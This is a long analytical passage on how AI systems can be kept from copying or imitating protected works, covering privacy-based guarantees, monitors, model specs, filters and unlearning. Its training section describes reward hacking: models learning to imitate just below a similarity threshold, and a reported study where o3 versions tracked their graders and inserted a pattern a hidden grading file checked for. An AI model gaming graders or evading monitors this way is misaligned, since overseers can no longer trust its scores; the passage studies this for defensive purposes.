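Someone who pastes a poem into a prompt and asks the model to repeat it is not blameless, because doing so would produce a copy in the clean room too. A children's author who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* can be blameless if she takes care not to reproduce it. The definition covers the user's final work, after any number of prompts and edits. Under mild assumptions, it also rules out tainted algorithms.

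The definition is clearly better than near access-freeness for assigning blame, but no one can check whether a user meets it. Users can't rerun their work with a retrained model, and they may not recognize what they half remember, as happened to George Harrison. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. He admits that his only good argument for this is that people who constantly encounter protected works usually avoid copying them.

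### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much a computation's result can depend on any one item of data. For two datasets that differ by one item, it requires that, for every set of possible results:

chance with one dataset ≤ e^ε × chance with the other + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stricter limits. Developers usually meet the requirement during training by capping each example's influence on every step and adding random noise. The guarantee covers the trained model itself, so it holds for anything a user does with the model afterwards. Extracting a story bit by bit therefore gets around near access-freeness but not differential privacy.

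Cohen proves that differentially private training gives clean-room protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no more than one item derives from any given protected work. A golden dataset could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both, and it could not include a thousand drawings of Snoopy. Duplicates matter because the factor e^ε applies once for each item. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, removing one item can change a probability by a factor of 2.7, but removing ten can change it by a factor of 22,000.

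For a golden dataset that gives access to N protected works, the theorem guarantees:

κ ≤ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Removing any one of the N works changes the dataset by one item, so the chance of copying that work is at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding up the N works gives most of the formula, and the extra β covers works outside the dataset. With δ at 0, the guaranteed limits on a user's risk are:

| Protected works and ε | β of one in a million | β of one in a billion |
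|---|---|---|
| 10,000 works, ε = 1 | 2.7% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 works, ε = 5 | No guarantee | 0.15% |
| 200,000 works, ε = 5 | No guarantee | 3% |

In the last row, a person who would accept a 10% risk for a wedding toast needs a β of about 3 in a billion. A novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 in 10^17, which is probably impossible. Cohen gives less strict figures for the two, 10^−6 and 10^−15, but they don't follow from his formula. He points out that adding up the risk from every work is very pessimistic, since a realistic picture of a bird will never infringe *The Cat in the Hat*.

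### Objections from copyright law

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that guarantees of this sort are too strict because they limit a model's use of facts, ideas and public-domain works and make no allowance for fair use. They also find the guarantees too lenient, because a model can learn a protected passage that appears in many training items while depending very little on any one of them.

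Cohen agrees with all of this but denies trying to reduce copyright to mathematics. He wants a condition that is sufficient to prevent copying, so he can accept one that is too strict, which later work might relax, but not one that is too lenient. That is a fair answer if developers treat the guarantee as a precaution, but it would be a poor one if a court treated failure to meet the guarantee as evidence of infringement, because many lawful models would fail.

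Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, make a more damaging objection to near access-freeness. As Cohen reports it, they argue that a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. If a novel is in one half of the training data and a review that quotes it at length is in the other, the models trained on each half may both reproduce the quoted passage, so the combined model may too. The combined model can satisfy the definition with a small k even though it has copied the novel.

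Cohen concedes that if an output closely matches a work in the training data, the developer can't deny having had access to that work by pointing to a hypothetical model trained without it. The method protects a developer only by making such outputs rare, and its guarantee is not a defence if one appears.

Quotations and other copies have to be removed, which is much harder than ordinary deduplication. MinHash can find a reprinted review but not a parody or a new drawing of a character, and whether one work derives from another may be a legal question. Cohen thinks it is hopeless to build a golden dataset big enough to train a large model from scratch. He considers one with tens of thousands of items expensive but feasible, and that might be enough for fine-tuning.

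However, fine-tuning leaves a large gap in the guarantee. If the original model had memorized a novel, it would reproduce the novel in the clean room too. A user who received a passage from the novel would then not count as blameless, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

Cohen also proposes a simpler rule for cases where copying does occur, which would require the developer to compensate the user if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could check this by searching the data, without having to reconstruct the user's prompts or state of mind.

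### Newer methods and their cost

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) write in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* that differential privacy often makes a model noticeably worse. Cohen is more optimistic about fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. Neither paper quantifies the loss, but recent work has measured it for methods based on near access-freeness.

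Segal and colleagues found that the original two-model algorithm can give very weak guarantees after fine-tuning, because memorization makes a few tokens far more likely in one model than in the other. For the worst 1% of prompts in one test, the bound allowed a token to become more than 100,000 times as likely as it was in the safe model. In each prediction, their variant keeps the effect of fine-tuning on only the ten tokens where it matters most and takes the rest from the model before fine-tuning. It then combines the two models much as the original algorithm does.

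In one experiment they fine-tuned models on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers and tried to extract the numbers. They measured quality separately, as the share of tokens that models predicted correctly in new text:

| | One model, no protection | Original algorithm | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ID numbers extracted | 73% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| Accuracy on mathematical abstracts | 47% | 50% | 50% |
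| Accuracy on stories | 37% | 41% | 39% |
| Accuracy on code | 67% | 70% | 72% |

The variant did not perform visibly worse than the unprotected model on these tests, but that model had again trained on only half the data. The method also assumes that no sensitive item, or anything equivalent to it, is in both halves.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a strong model trained on ordinary web data with a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, without splitting the data. For each token, the program follows the strong model as closely as it can within a budget for how far the output may diverge from the safe model's predictions. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the starting budget is smaller if the prompt looks like something the strong model has memorized.

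They measured copying on passages from 16 novels that are still in copyright. At settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between Llama 3.1 70B and the safe model, the best results were:

| | Safe model alone | Anchored decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims that were correct | 9% | 53% |
| Fluency, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.02 |

He and colleagues describe this as close to the strong model's own quality, and generation was only about 1.1 times slower. The guarantee is much less impressive than the results. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, points out that the budget grows with every token, so a long answer can diverge a great deal from what the safe model would produce. At the published setting, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats (units like bits, but based on powers of e instead of 2). The safe model's chance of producing a typical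 50-token protected passage is about e^−160, so a budget above about 160 nats allows the combined model to reproduce that passage every time.

Vijayavallabh found that the published budget was too large to guarantee anything about the 758 passages he tested. The drop in copying that He and colleagues measured is real, but it is evidence only about the passages and prompts they tried. A smaller budget of 100 nats guarantees only that the chance of producing the typical passage is below 63%. At that budget, an AI judge rated the answers no better than the safe model's own.

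Vijayavallabh's alternative is to generate 64 drafts with the safe model and have another model choose the best. This can't make any output more than 64 times as likely as it was under the safe model alone, so k is 6 bits however long the answer is. The chance of producing the typical 50-token passage stays below 1 in 10^67. The AI judge preferred the chosen drafts to single ones, but generating them took about 22 times as much computation as anchored decoding. The method also can't supply knowledge that the safe model lacks. It answered 19% of trivia questions correctly, while anchored decoding reached 62% with a budget so large that it was simply running the strong model. None of the configurations he tried combined checkable protection with competitive quality at an acceptable level of computation.

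### Resemblance that these guarantees allow

All these guarantees concern where an output came from, so they allow likenesses that don't depend on the protected work. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes that an AI output should infringe a work only if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data.

In a simple version of their model, four works lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the system can generate anything between two works it trained on. An output at 1 is identical to the second work but doesn't infringe it, because the system could have generated the same output by blending the works at 0 and 2. An output at 0.5 matches none of the works but infringes the one at 0, because the system couldn't have generated it without training on that work. A rule that prohibited only very close resemblance would decide both cases the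 other way.

Vyas and colleagues say their algorithms don't address trademarks. A guarantee about individual works isn't enough for a mark like Getty's watermark, which appeared on so many photographs that removing any one would hardly affect a model's ability to draw it. A developer could treat the watermark as the protected item and exclude every picture that carries it. That should prevent the model from learning the watermark, but the developer could still infringe somebody else's trademark by coincidence, as Nescher did when he named his boats.

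The same is true of voices. If Google trained NotebookLM's male host only on an actor who happens to sound like David Greene, the result is a safe model for Greene's broadcasts, with k equal to 0, but listeners will still hear the likeness. Even if Suno trained v6 only on licensed music, as the company says, a song from v6 could still have a voice that blues fans take for Buddy Guy's.

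## Writing a resemblance ban into an AI system's specification

Limits on training can't stop a model from sounding like Buddy Guy by coincidence. To prevent that, a developer needs an output-based specification, which states what a system must not produce and sets no condition on how the system produced it. For a resemblance ban, the developer has to supply a protected set W, a comparator s that scores how similar two works are, and a threshold t. An output y then breaks the rule if:

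s(y, w) > t for at least one w in W

In the invented music library that screens the tunes people send it, W is the library's million tunes, s counts how many of the twelve notes agree, and t is 10, so a tune with eleven matching notes breaks the rule. Anyone can prove a breach by pointing to one library tune that matches too closely. Proving compliance means ruling out all million, which a program can do with only the tune, the library and the scoring method.

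The formula is only as precise as its inputs. If W is "every song in copyright anywhere", the rule still makes sense, but nobody has such a list to give the program.

### What a monitor can enforce

In "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before it breaks one. The monitor can observe what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

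A safety property is a rule that some identifiable bad thing never happens. Whether a run of the program breaks the rule depends on that run alone. A breach happens at a definite point in the run, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing need not be dangerous, so "never print the letter q" is a safety property.

A resemblance ban is a safety property if the monitor checks each finished output before releasing it. The bad event it rules out is then the release of a forbidden output. But many chatbots display words as the model generates them. If a long answer opens with a protected poem, the answer's similarity to the poem starts at 1 and then falls, so the breach would disappear as the answer got longer. A developer can avoid this by banning any passage that is too similar to a protected one, because later text can't remove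 a passage the user has already seen.

Since a system that never answers never breaks the ban either, the developer also has to specify what the system should still do.

### Why no single output reveals copying

A ban on copying compares what happened with what would have happened without the original. For a model, that means giving the same prompt to a second model that never had access to the protected work:

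the model copied w if its output resembles w and the second model's output does not

A monitor that checks only Beth's notes must treat them the same way whether or not she copied them from Adam. However well it compares the two tunes, it must either allow hers and miss any copying, or block hers and sometimes penalize Beth for her own work.

Clarkson and Schneider gave rules of this kind a name in "Hyperproperties" (2010). An ordinary property can be checked one run at a time, so they define it as a set of allowed runs. A hyperproperty applies to all of a system's possible runs taken together, so it is a set of allowed sets of runs. One example is a limit on a system's average response time, since no single slow response breaks it. Another is noninterference, a security rule under which secret activity must not affect what outsiders see. Detecting a leak means comparing a run that includes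 the secret activity with one that doesn't. "Do not copy" has the same form as noninterference, with the protected work in place of the secret.

Some hyperproperties are easier to test than others. If a model used no randomness, two outputs, one from each model, would be enough to show copying. Real models use randomness, so a tester has to compare how often each model produces a likeness, much as near access-freeness compares probabilities. In both cases, someone has to train the second model.

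A developer can also turn a resemblance ban into a hyperproperty by accident. The rule "No more than one output in 10,000 may resemble a protected work" doesn't depend on an output's origin, but one such output isn't enough to break it, so a tester has to estimate a rate from many outputs.

When a monitor can't enforce the rule a developer wants, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a certain file. This prevents the program from leaking the file afterwards, but also blocks unrelated messages. A similar rule for a chatbot would be "never closely match an article the system has opened in this conversation." A monitor can apply this rule using the output and a log of opened articles.

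The chatbot rule works much like the way courts infer copying from access and similarity, and it gives the same wrong result when a system would have written the passage anyway. Extending the rule to everything in the training data would turn it into a plain ban on resemblance.

### Judging the result or the process

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. They can score only its finished answer, which is called outcome supervision, or score the steps it took, which is called process supervision. A model that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out would pass under outcome supervision but fail under process supervision.

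A resemblance rule suits outcome supervision, because a grader can score a finished song. A copying rule needs evidence about how the song was made, such as the user's prompt, the documents the system fetched and the training records. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is a poor record of copying, because a model can reproduce a memorized lyric without mentioning its source. A log of fetched documents is more reliable, because separate software keeps it.

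#### A limit on the system's own acts

A ban on producing imitations is also different from a goal of reducing imitation. Suppose an AI agent manages files for a design studio and finds a staff designer's poster that looks very like a famous painting. Under the ban, the agent must not draw such a poster itself, whereas the goal would give it a reason to delete the poster, alter it or report the designer. The goal would even give it a reason to produce one imitation if that would prevent two others.

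The ban is the safer rule to write, since nobody at the studio asked the agent to police the people there. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly treats the much broader goal of benefiting humanity as the company's own, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. Anthropic also describes the absolute prohibitions in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave, as limits on Claude's own actions.

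If a resemblance ban limits only a system's own acts, the system can evade it by getting another program to make the imitation. OpenAI addresses this loophole in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version prohibits models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A resemblance ban with that addition covers imitations the system asks others to make, without making it responsible for imitations it didn't request.

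### Training against a similarity score

A developer can train the model to avoid forbidden outputs as well as block them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The simplest way to include a resemblance ban is to subtract a penalty from the score of any output whose similarity to a protected work reaches the threshold.

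Here is how three drafts of a song might score if the grader rates quality out of 10. One scheme subtracts 5 points from a similarity of 0.8 upwards, and the other subtracts 5 times the similarity, however low it is:

| Draft | Quality | Similarity to nearest protected song | Score with penalty from 0.8 | Score with proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tune | 6.0 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
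| A lightly disguised hit | 7.5 | 0.79 | 7.5 | 3.55 |
| A close copy of the hit | 7.6 | 0.85 | 2.6 | 3.35 |

With a penalty that starts at 0.8, the disguised hit gets the best total score. Training therefore teaches the model to imitate up to just below the threshold whenever imitation improves the quality score, though a model can't control similarity that precisely. If its similarity scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05, outputs averaging 0.79 would exceed the limit 42% of the time, and outputs averaging 0.70 only about 2%. So the outputs would probably cluster somewhat below 0.8.

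The proportional penalty favors the new tune, but it also penalizes harmless resemblance. A twelve-bar blues has to resemble other blues, and two accurate weather reports for the same day will share most of their content. To reduce the penalty, a model might write blues that stray from the form and weather reports that are less accurate.

If the developer only wanted similarity below 0.8, the disguised hit complies at 0.79 and the training worked. The training failed if 0.8 was a stand-in for something else, such as whether listeners would recognize the hit. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 doesn't solve this, because the model can disguise the hit until it scores just below 0.7. The lower threshold also penalizes more innocent songs.

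A model can also evade a comparator by making changes the comparator doesn't correct for. Raising a recording by two semitones defeats most audio fingerprints, so a model trained against one could learn to transpose the melodies it reproduces. It doesn't need to understand the fingerprint, because training reinforces any output that scores well.

#### Evidence that models track their graders

A more capable model might go further and adjust its behavior to what it has learned about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want.

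To separate the two, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish. The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

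| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents claimed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents claimed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations with morally unimportant preferences, such as the choice of quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts without a grader, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents claimed. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, training it to cheat on tests increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

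One of their selected transcripts is close to the problem of a similarity detector. A version of o3 found a hidden grading file that checked for a certain code pattern, and added that pattern to its program even though it was irrelevant to the task. Reading a model's reasoning won't reliably catch such behavior. In tests that targeted reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

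None of these experiments involved imitation or a similarity detector, and the strongest results come from models without the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards, but not whether a similarity penalty would do so or how large the effect would be.

A good score from a near-copy detector may be misleading, because the model may avoid near-copies only where it has learned that something checks for them. It could then produce them in a language the detector doesn't cover and still score perfectly.

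The same method could test for this. A researcher could train one copy of a model on documents claiming that the detector compares only wording, and another on documents claiming that it compares only plots, then ask both for imitations. If the first copy borrowed plots but reworded them, and the second borrowed sentences but changed the plots, both would be working around the detector. A model that had learned to avoid borrowing either wording or plots should behave much the same whichever documents it was trained on.

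A check that takes less work is to reserve a different comparator for testing. If similarity falls according to the training comparator but not the reserved one, the model has probably learned to satisfy the training comparator in particular. This check can still fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found models that chose the user's preference because they inferred that the evaluators wanted them to.

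### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Developers who write a resemblance ban into an AI system's specification have few examples to follow. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing specifications, though developers around the world have begun to publish them.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Most of the five values affect imitation, though none is specifically about it. If someone asks for a speech in the voice of a living senator,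 faithfulness is a reason to write it, but honesty matters if the user plans to present it as real. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms. For a journalist or scholar, those would include crediting borrowed words.

#### Creators' rights

OpenAI (2024) listed "Respect creators and their rights" among the rules in the first version of its Model Spec. Mowshowitz quotes the clause in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The rule came with examples about song lyrics and a paywalled article. It allowed a model to discuss any work, quote a short excerpt within fair use, and reproduce text that was in the public domain or supplied by the user.

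Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help people infringe them. It also says that analysis, brief quotation and parody are usually legitimate.

Neither clause sets a similarity threshold or explains what to do about coincidental likeness. But Anthropic's clause refers to infringement, so it brings in the law's own conditions, which for copyright include copying. OpenAI's top-level rules have a similar effect. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. To follow either document to the letter, a model would therefore need to determine where a resemblance came from, which it usually can't do.

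#### Style and impersonation

OpenAI treats imitating a way of speaking as an ordinary request in at least one case. In an example from the October 2025 version of the Spec, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, and the request overrides the default against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). But a pirate is a stock character, so the example doesn't settle what to do when a user names a living novelist. Anthropic's acceptance of parody is more helpful, because a parody usually has to imitate its target's style.

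For voices, OpenAI once had a much more exact rule. The February 2025 rules, which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, required ChatGPT's voice mode to keep to a preset voice, even if the user asked for another. Under such a rule, a monitor compares the output with the one voice it should match, rather than with every voice that somebody might own. This check is far easier, but it protects other people only if the preset doesn't sound like any of them. One preset, Sky, reminded listeners of Scarlett Johansson.

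Anthropic treats one kind of impersonation as deception. Claude may play a character, but it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This rule would stop Claude from persuading a caller that they are talking to a real senator, but Claude could still write in the senator's style for someone who knows it is an AI.

#### What each clause depends on

The clauses differ in what someone would have to know to apply them:

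| Clause | What decides whether the model broke it |
|---|---|
| Creators' rights (OpenAI, 2024) | The output, who supplied the text, and the work's legal status |
| Preset voice (OpenAI, February 2025) | The output |
| Confidential instructions (OpenAI, October 2025) | The output, and whether its content came from a private message |
| Illicit behavior (OpenAI, October 2025) | What the user has revealed about their intent |
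| Creators' rights (Anthropic, 2026) | Whether the use infringes, which can depend on origin and context |
| Denying being an AI (Anthropic, 2026) | The output, and whether the question was sincere |

OpenAI's clause on confidential instructions comes closest to a resemblance ban with a generous threshold. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can give them instructions that users don't see. The model must not reveal these word for word, or in "paraphrased, structural, or procedural forms that could enable reconstruction". This rule is broader than any exact-match rule, but it is also fairly practical to check, because it protects a single text and the monitor can have a copy of it.

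The clause on illicit behavior depends on intent instead. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it. If the user says the figure is for building the bomb, the model should refuse. The answer is about 4.19 cubic metres in both cases, so a monitor couldn't apply the rule from the answer alone but could if it also had the request. A rule about stated intent can therefore be a safety property of the whole conversation, unlike a rule against copying from the training data. The rule fails when a user doesn't mention wanting to build the bomb.

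OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that spam and scams are hard to address through a model's behavior, because they depend on how people use the text afterwards. Imitation presents the same difficulty, since a recording that mimics a politician may be played as a joke at a party and later used in a fraud.

Neither document monitors a model's output. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution in training, where the model critiques and revises its own answers using the constitution's principles. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its products did not yet fully reflect the Spec. A clause against printing lyrics can make a model less likely to print them, but it doesn't block them if the model prints them anyway.

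### Fixed rules or judgment

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine fixed rules with judgment, but in different proportions. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's five values as rules of action and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character. He thinks this difference has, if anything, widened. The legal scholar Yuval Shany reads Anthropic's constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. TechInformed reports that Anthropic still keeps "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behavior. These cover dangers such as biological weapons, and none concerns imitating an author or a singer.

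The best argument for fixed rules is that their results are predictable. OpenAI made this argument for its default instructions in 2025, saying that a model could in theory work out many answers from general principles, but that this would be impractical and would probably make its behavior less predictable. A novelist who wants to know whether a chatbot will print her first chapter would surely prefer a definite answer. Fixed rules are also harder to argue with. A user who falsely claims to be the novelist might sway a model that weighs each request on its merits, but the claim wouldn't affect a program that compares strings of words.

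Anthropic, as quoted in Fortune, argues that good judgment requires models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Rules about resemblance offer many examples that support this view. Suppose a developer limits quotations from song lyrics to 15 words per answer. A critic analyzing a 20-word verse can't get all of it in one answer, but a patient user can still collect a whole 240-word song in 16 answers. The developer could count words across the conversation, but the user could then start a new one. An exception for critics would require the model to judge who is a critic.

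OpenAI has moved somewhat toward this view. Mowshowitz quotes the October 2026 Spec, which warns against a model that "follows instructions only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval". The song at 0.79 is a fairly good example of that behavior.

But a model can judge only from the facts it has, and it usually can't tell whether a user has a licence or whether the singer has agreed to be imitated. When a user's intent was unclear, OpenAI's 2025 guidance was typically to assume the best and help, and never to ask about intent just to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible when a user asks for the volume of a sphere, but less sensible when they ask for a cloned voice, because the person who may be harmed isn't in the conversation to object.

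Examples could guide a model's judgment, but only if they are difficult enough. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Spec is that many of its added examples have several sufficient reasons for the same answer, so they don't show what to do in a hard case. An example about a parody that keeps the original's whole chorus would teach a model much more about imitation than one about declining to print an entire novel, because there are reasons both to allow the parody and to refuse it.

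For long near-verbatim passages, a fixed rule seems better to me than a policy of using judgment, because text comparison can identify them reliably and few facts about the user would change whether the system should produce them.

Style is a much better subject for judgment, since no comparator can tell a protected expression from a manner that anyone may use.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

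A developer can also leave enforcement to a separate filter, usually a much smaller program than the model. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that such filters have limits. They consider input filters, which screen prompts before they reach the model, and output filters, which screen its answers.

Their result on input filters is that some models respond to harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from innocent ones. It holds for any definition of harm, but it depends on several assumptions:

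- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough that the filter can't simply list them.
- Certain cryptographic tools exist, including time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that any particular chatbot is one of them. Ball and colleagues answer that an outside body imposing a filter can't inspect the model, so the filter would have to work for every model. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter as a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often filters would fail in practice.

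The researchers also tested two real filters on 1,097 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When they disguised the prompts, those figures rose to as much as 88% and 92%. The tests concerned harmful content in general, not imitation.

The theorem on input filters applies to resemblance because it holds regardless of what the developer wants to prevent. A filter that checks for requests to reproduce a song could miss a disguised request, no matter how good its list of songs is.

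The theorem on output filters is stronger in one way, since it covers filters that run for longer than the model. But it assumes that neither the filter nor the model can directly measure the harm, which may take far longer to assess than the answer took to write. Ball and colleagues point out that if harmful outputs are easy to recognize, an output filter is trivial to build. Violations of a ban with a listed protected set, a computable comparator and a fixed threshold are easy to recognize, since comparing two lyrics, for example, takes much less ability than writing one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out enforcing such a ban.

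A simple program can supply all the judgment that a ban on near-verbatim lyrics requires. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, concluded more broadly that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, which is too strong a claim for such a ban.

A filter would probably have more trouble enforcing a rule about whether an output will confuse buyers or damage an author's sales, because those effects depend on how people react after the output is released. Ball and colleagues don't prove that such rules are impossible to enforce, since their theorem concerns a measure of harm chosen for the proof. A developer could make the rule checkable by substituting a similarity score for people's reactions, but a model trained against that score could learn to produce confusing outputs that score just below the permitted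 limit.

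## How well the bans are enforced

A developer can leave protected works out of the training data, make a trained model unlearn them, block certain prompts or filter the outputs. If somebody still publishes an imitation, a platform can take it down. All of these measures miss some imitations and stop some innocent work.

### Removing works from the training data

The surest way to remove a work from a model is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch, so that the deleted file has no effect on the new model. But the new model may still produce something very similar to the work, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

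One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained on roughly 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set had no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's photographs from places like Disney World. When a user types "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a character that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's.

Deleting only the studio's own pictures is therefore too narrow, but broader deletion soon removes more than intended. A developer trying to remove Spider-Man could delete every official picture and still leave pictures of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue might work, but it would make the image generator much worse. The method provides no rule for deciding how much to delete between these two extremes.

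Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment showed the same problem with text. A new model could still complete many of the deleted passages until the researchers also deleted every short overlap with them. If applied to millions of protected books, that stricter rule would also delete many stock phrases and lawful quotations.

Removing forbidden material from training data works better when the material is easy to find. After Stability AI filtered the training data for its later models, the judge in the Getty case saw no evidence that those models produced Getty's watermarks in real use. A watermark is easier to find than a character like Spider-Man because it looks much the same on every photograph, while Spider-Man can appear in any pose and be drawn by anyone.

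A developer might also retrain a model without the plaintiff's work and offer as evidence that it still draws the disputed picture. Bogen and colleagues warn that other copies or derivative works may remain in the data. If the retrained model doesn't draw the picture, that is also weak evidence, because randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, can lead two models trained on identical data to give quite different outputs.

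### Unlearning

Retraining a large model for every deletion request would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust the existing one. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, reverses ordinary training by changing the model's parameters to make the next word of a passage less likely instead of more likely. Other methods also train the model on text it should keep, or make it more likely to refuse. Bogen and colleagues point out that most of these methods only make certain outputs rarer, so "unlearning" is a misleading name for them.

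Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of such methods for copyright in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. In one part of their test, CoTaEval, they trained Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, on CNN articles and then treated some of the articles as blocked. They gave the model the opening of each blocked article and compared its continuation with the original, using eight measures of similarity. They also asked it factual questions about the articles, because copyright does not protect facts.

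| Method | Win rate at avoiding similarity | Factual score, blocked articles | Factual score, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Instruction not to reproduce protected text | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| MemFree, an output filter | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 |
| Gradient difference, which also trains on text to keep | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 |
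| Preference optimization, which teaches the model to refuse | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 |

The win rate is the chance that a method did better than another method picked at random, on the same passage and measure. It ranks the methods but doesn't show how much copying remained. A win rate of 66.2% could mean that preference optimization stopped nearly all the copying, or that it stopped only a little and the other methods stopped even less.

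The unlearning methods cut the model's factual score by roughly 30% to 60%, and by about as much on articles that nobody had asked to block. Meeting one newspaper's demand for removal would therefore also make the model worse at answering questions about another newspaper's reporting.

Unlearned text can also come back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Quantization stores a model's parameters with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after quantization to four bits. These methods change the parameters only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. Developers routinely quantize models, so the text could return without anybody trying to recover it.

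Llama 2 is now an old model, and some later methods lose much less quality. Anchored decoding, for example, removed much of the copying that its developers measured and stayed close to the strong model's quality. But it doesn't remove what the model has memorized, and it guaranteed very little at its published settings.

### Blocking prompts

The simplest way to filter prompts is to block those that contain forbidden names, as Suno says it does with artists. This misses many prompts that produce well-known characters. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that image and video generators drew copyrighted characters even when users hadn't named them. The words "videogame, plumber" alone consistently produced Mario.

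Someone who types those words may want Mario or may want an original plumber for a new game. Refusing the request fails the second user, but allowing it may give them an infringing picture they never asked for. The researchers therefore scored each picture on whether the character appeared and whether the picture still matched what the user wanted. They found that rewriting the prompt, as OpenAI's image generator DALL·E did, wasn't enough unless it was combined with instructions about what the generator should avoid.

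In Chiba-Okabe and Su's later test, that combination stopped nearly all the characters that users described without naming. But the system was given the character to avoid, which a real prompt filter would have to identify from the request.

### Restrictions on video generators

When OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, living people had to consent before users could put them in a video, but copyright owners had to opt out if they didn't want their characters used. Users quickly made videos of famous characters, studios complained, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners controls closer to an opt-in.

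The default determines which characters are protected. If owners must opt out, a character is unprotected until its owner asks for protection. If owners must opt in, the developer has to recognize every character that somebody might own, including those no owner has listed, so it is more likely to refuse an original character that looks familiar.

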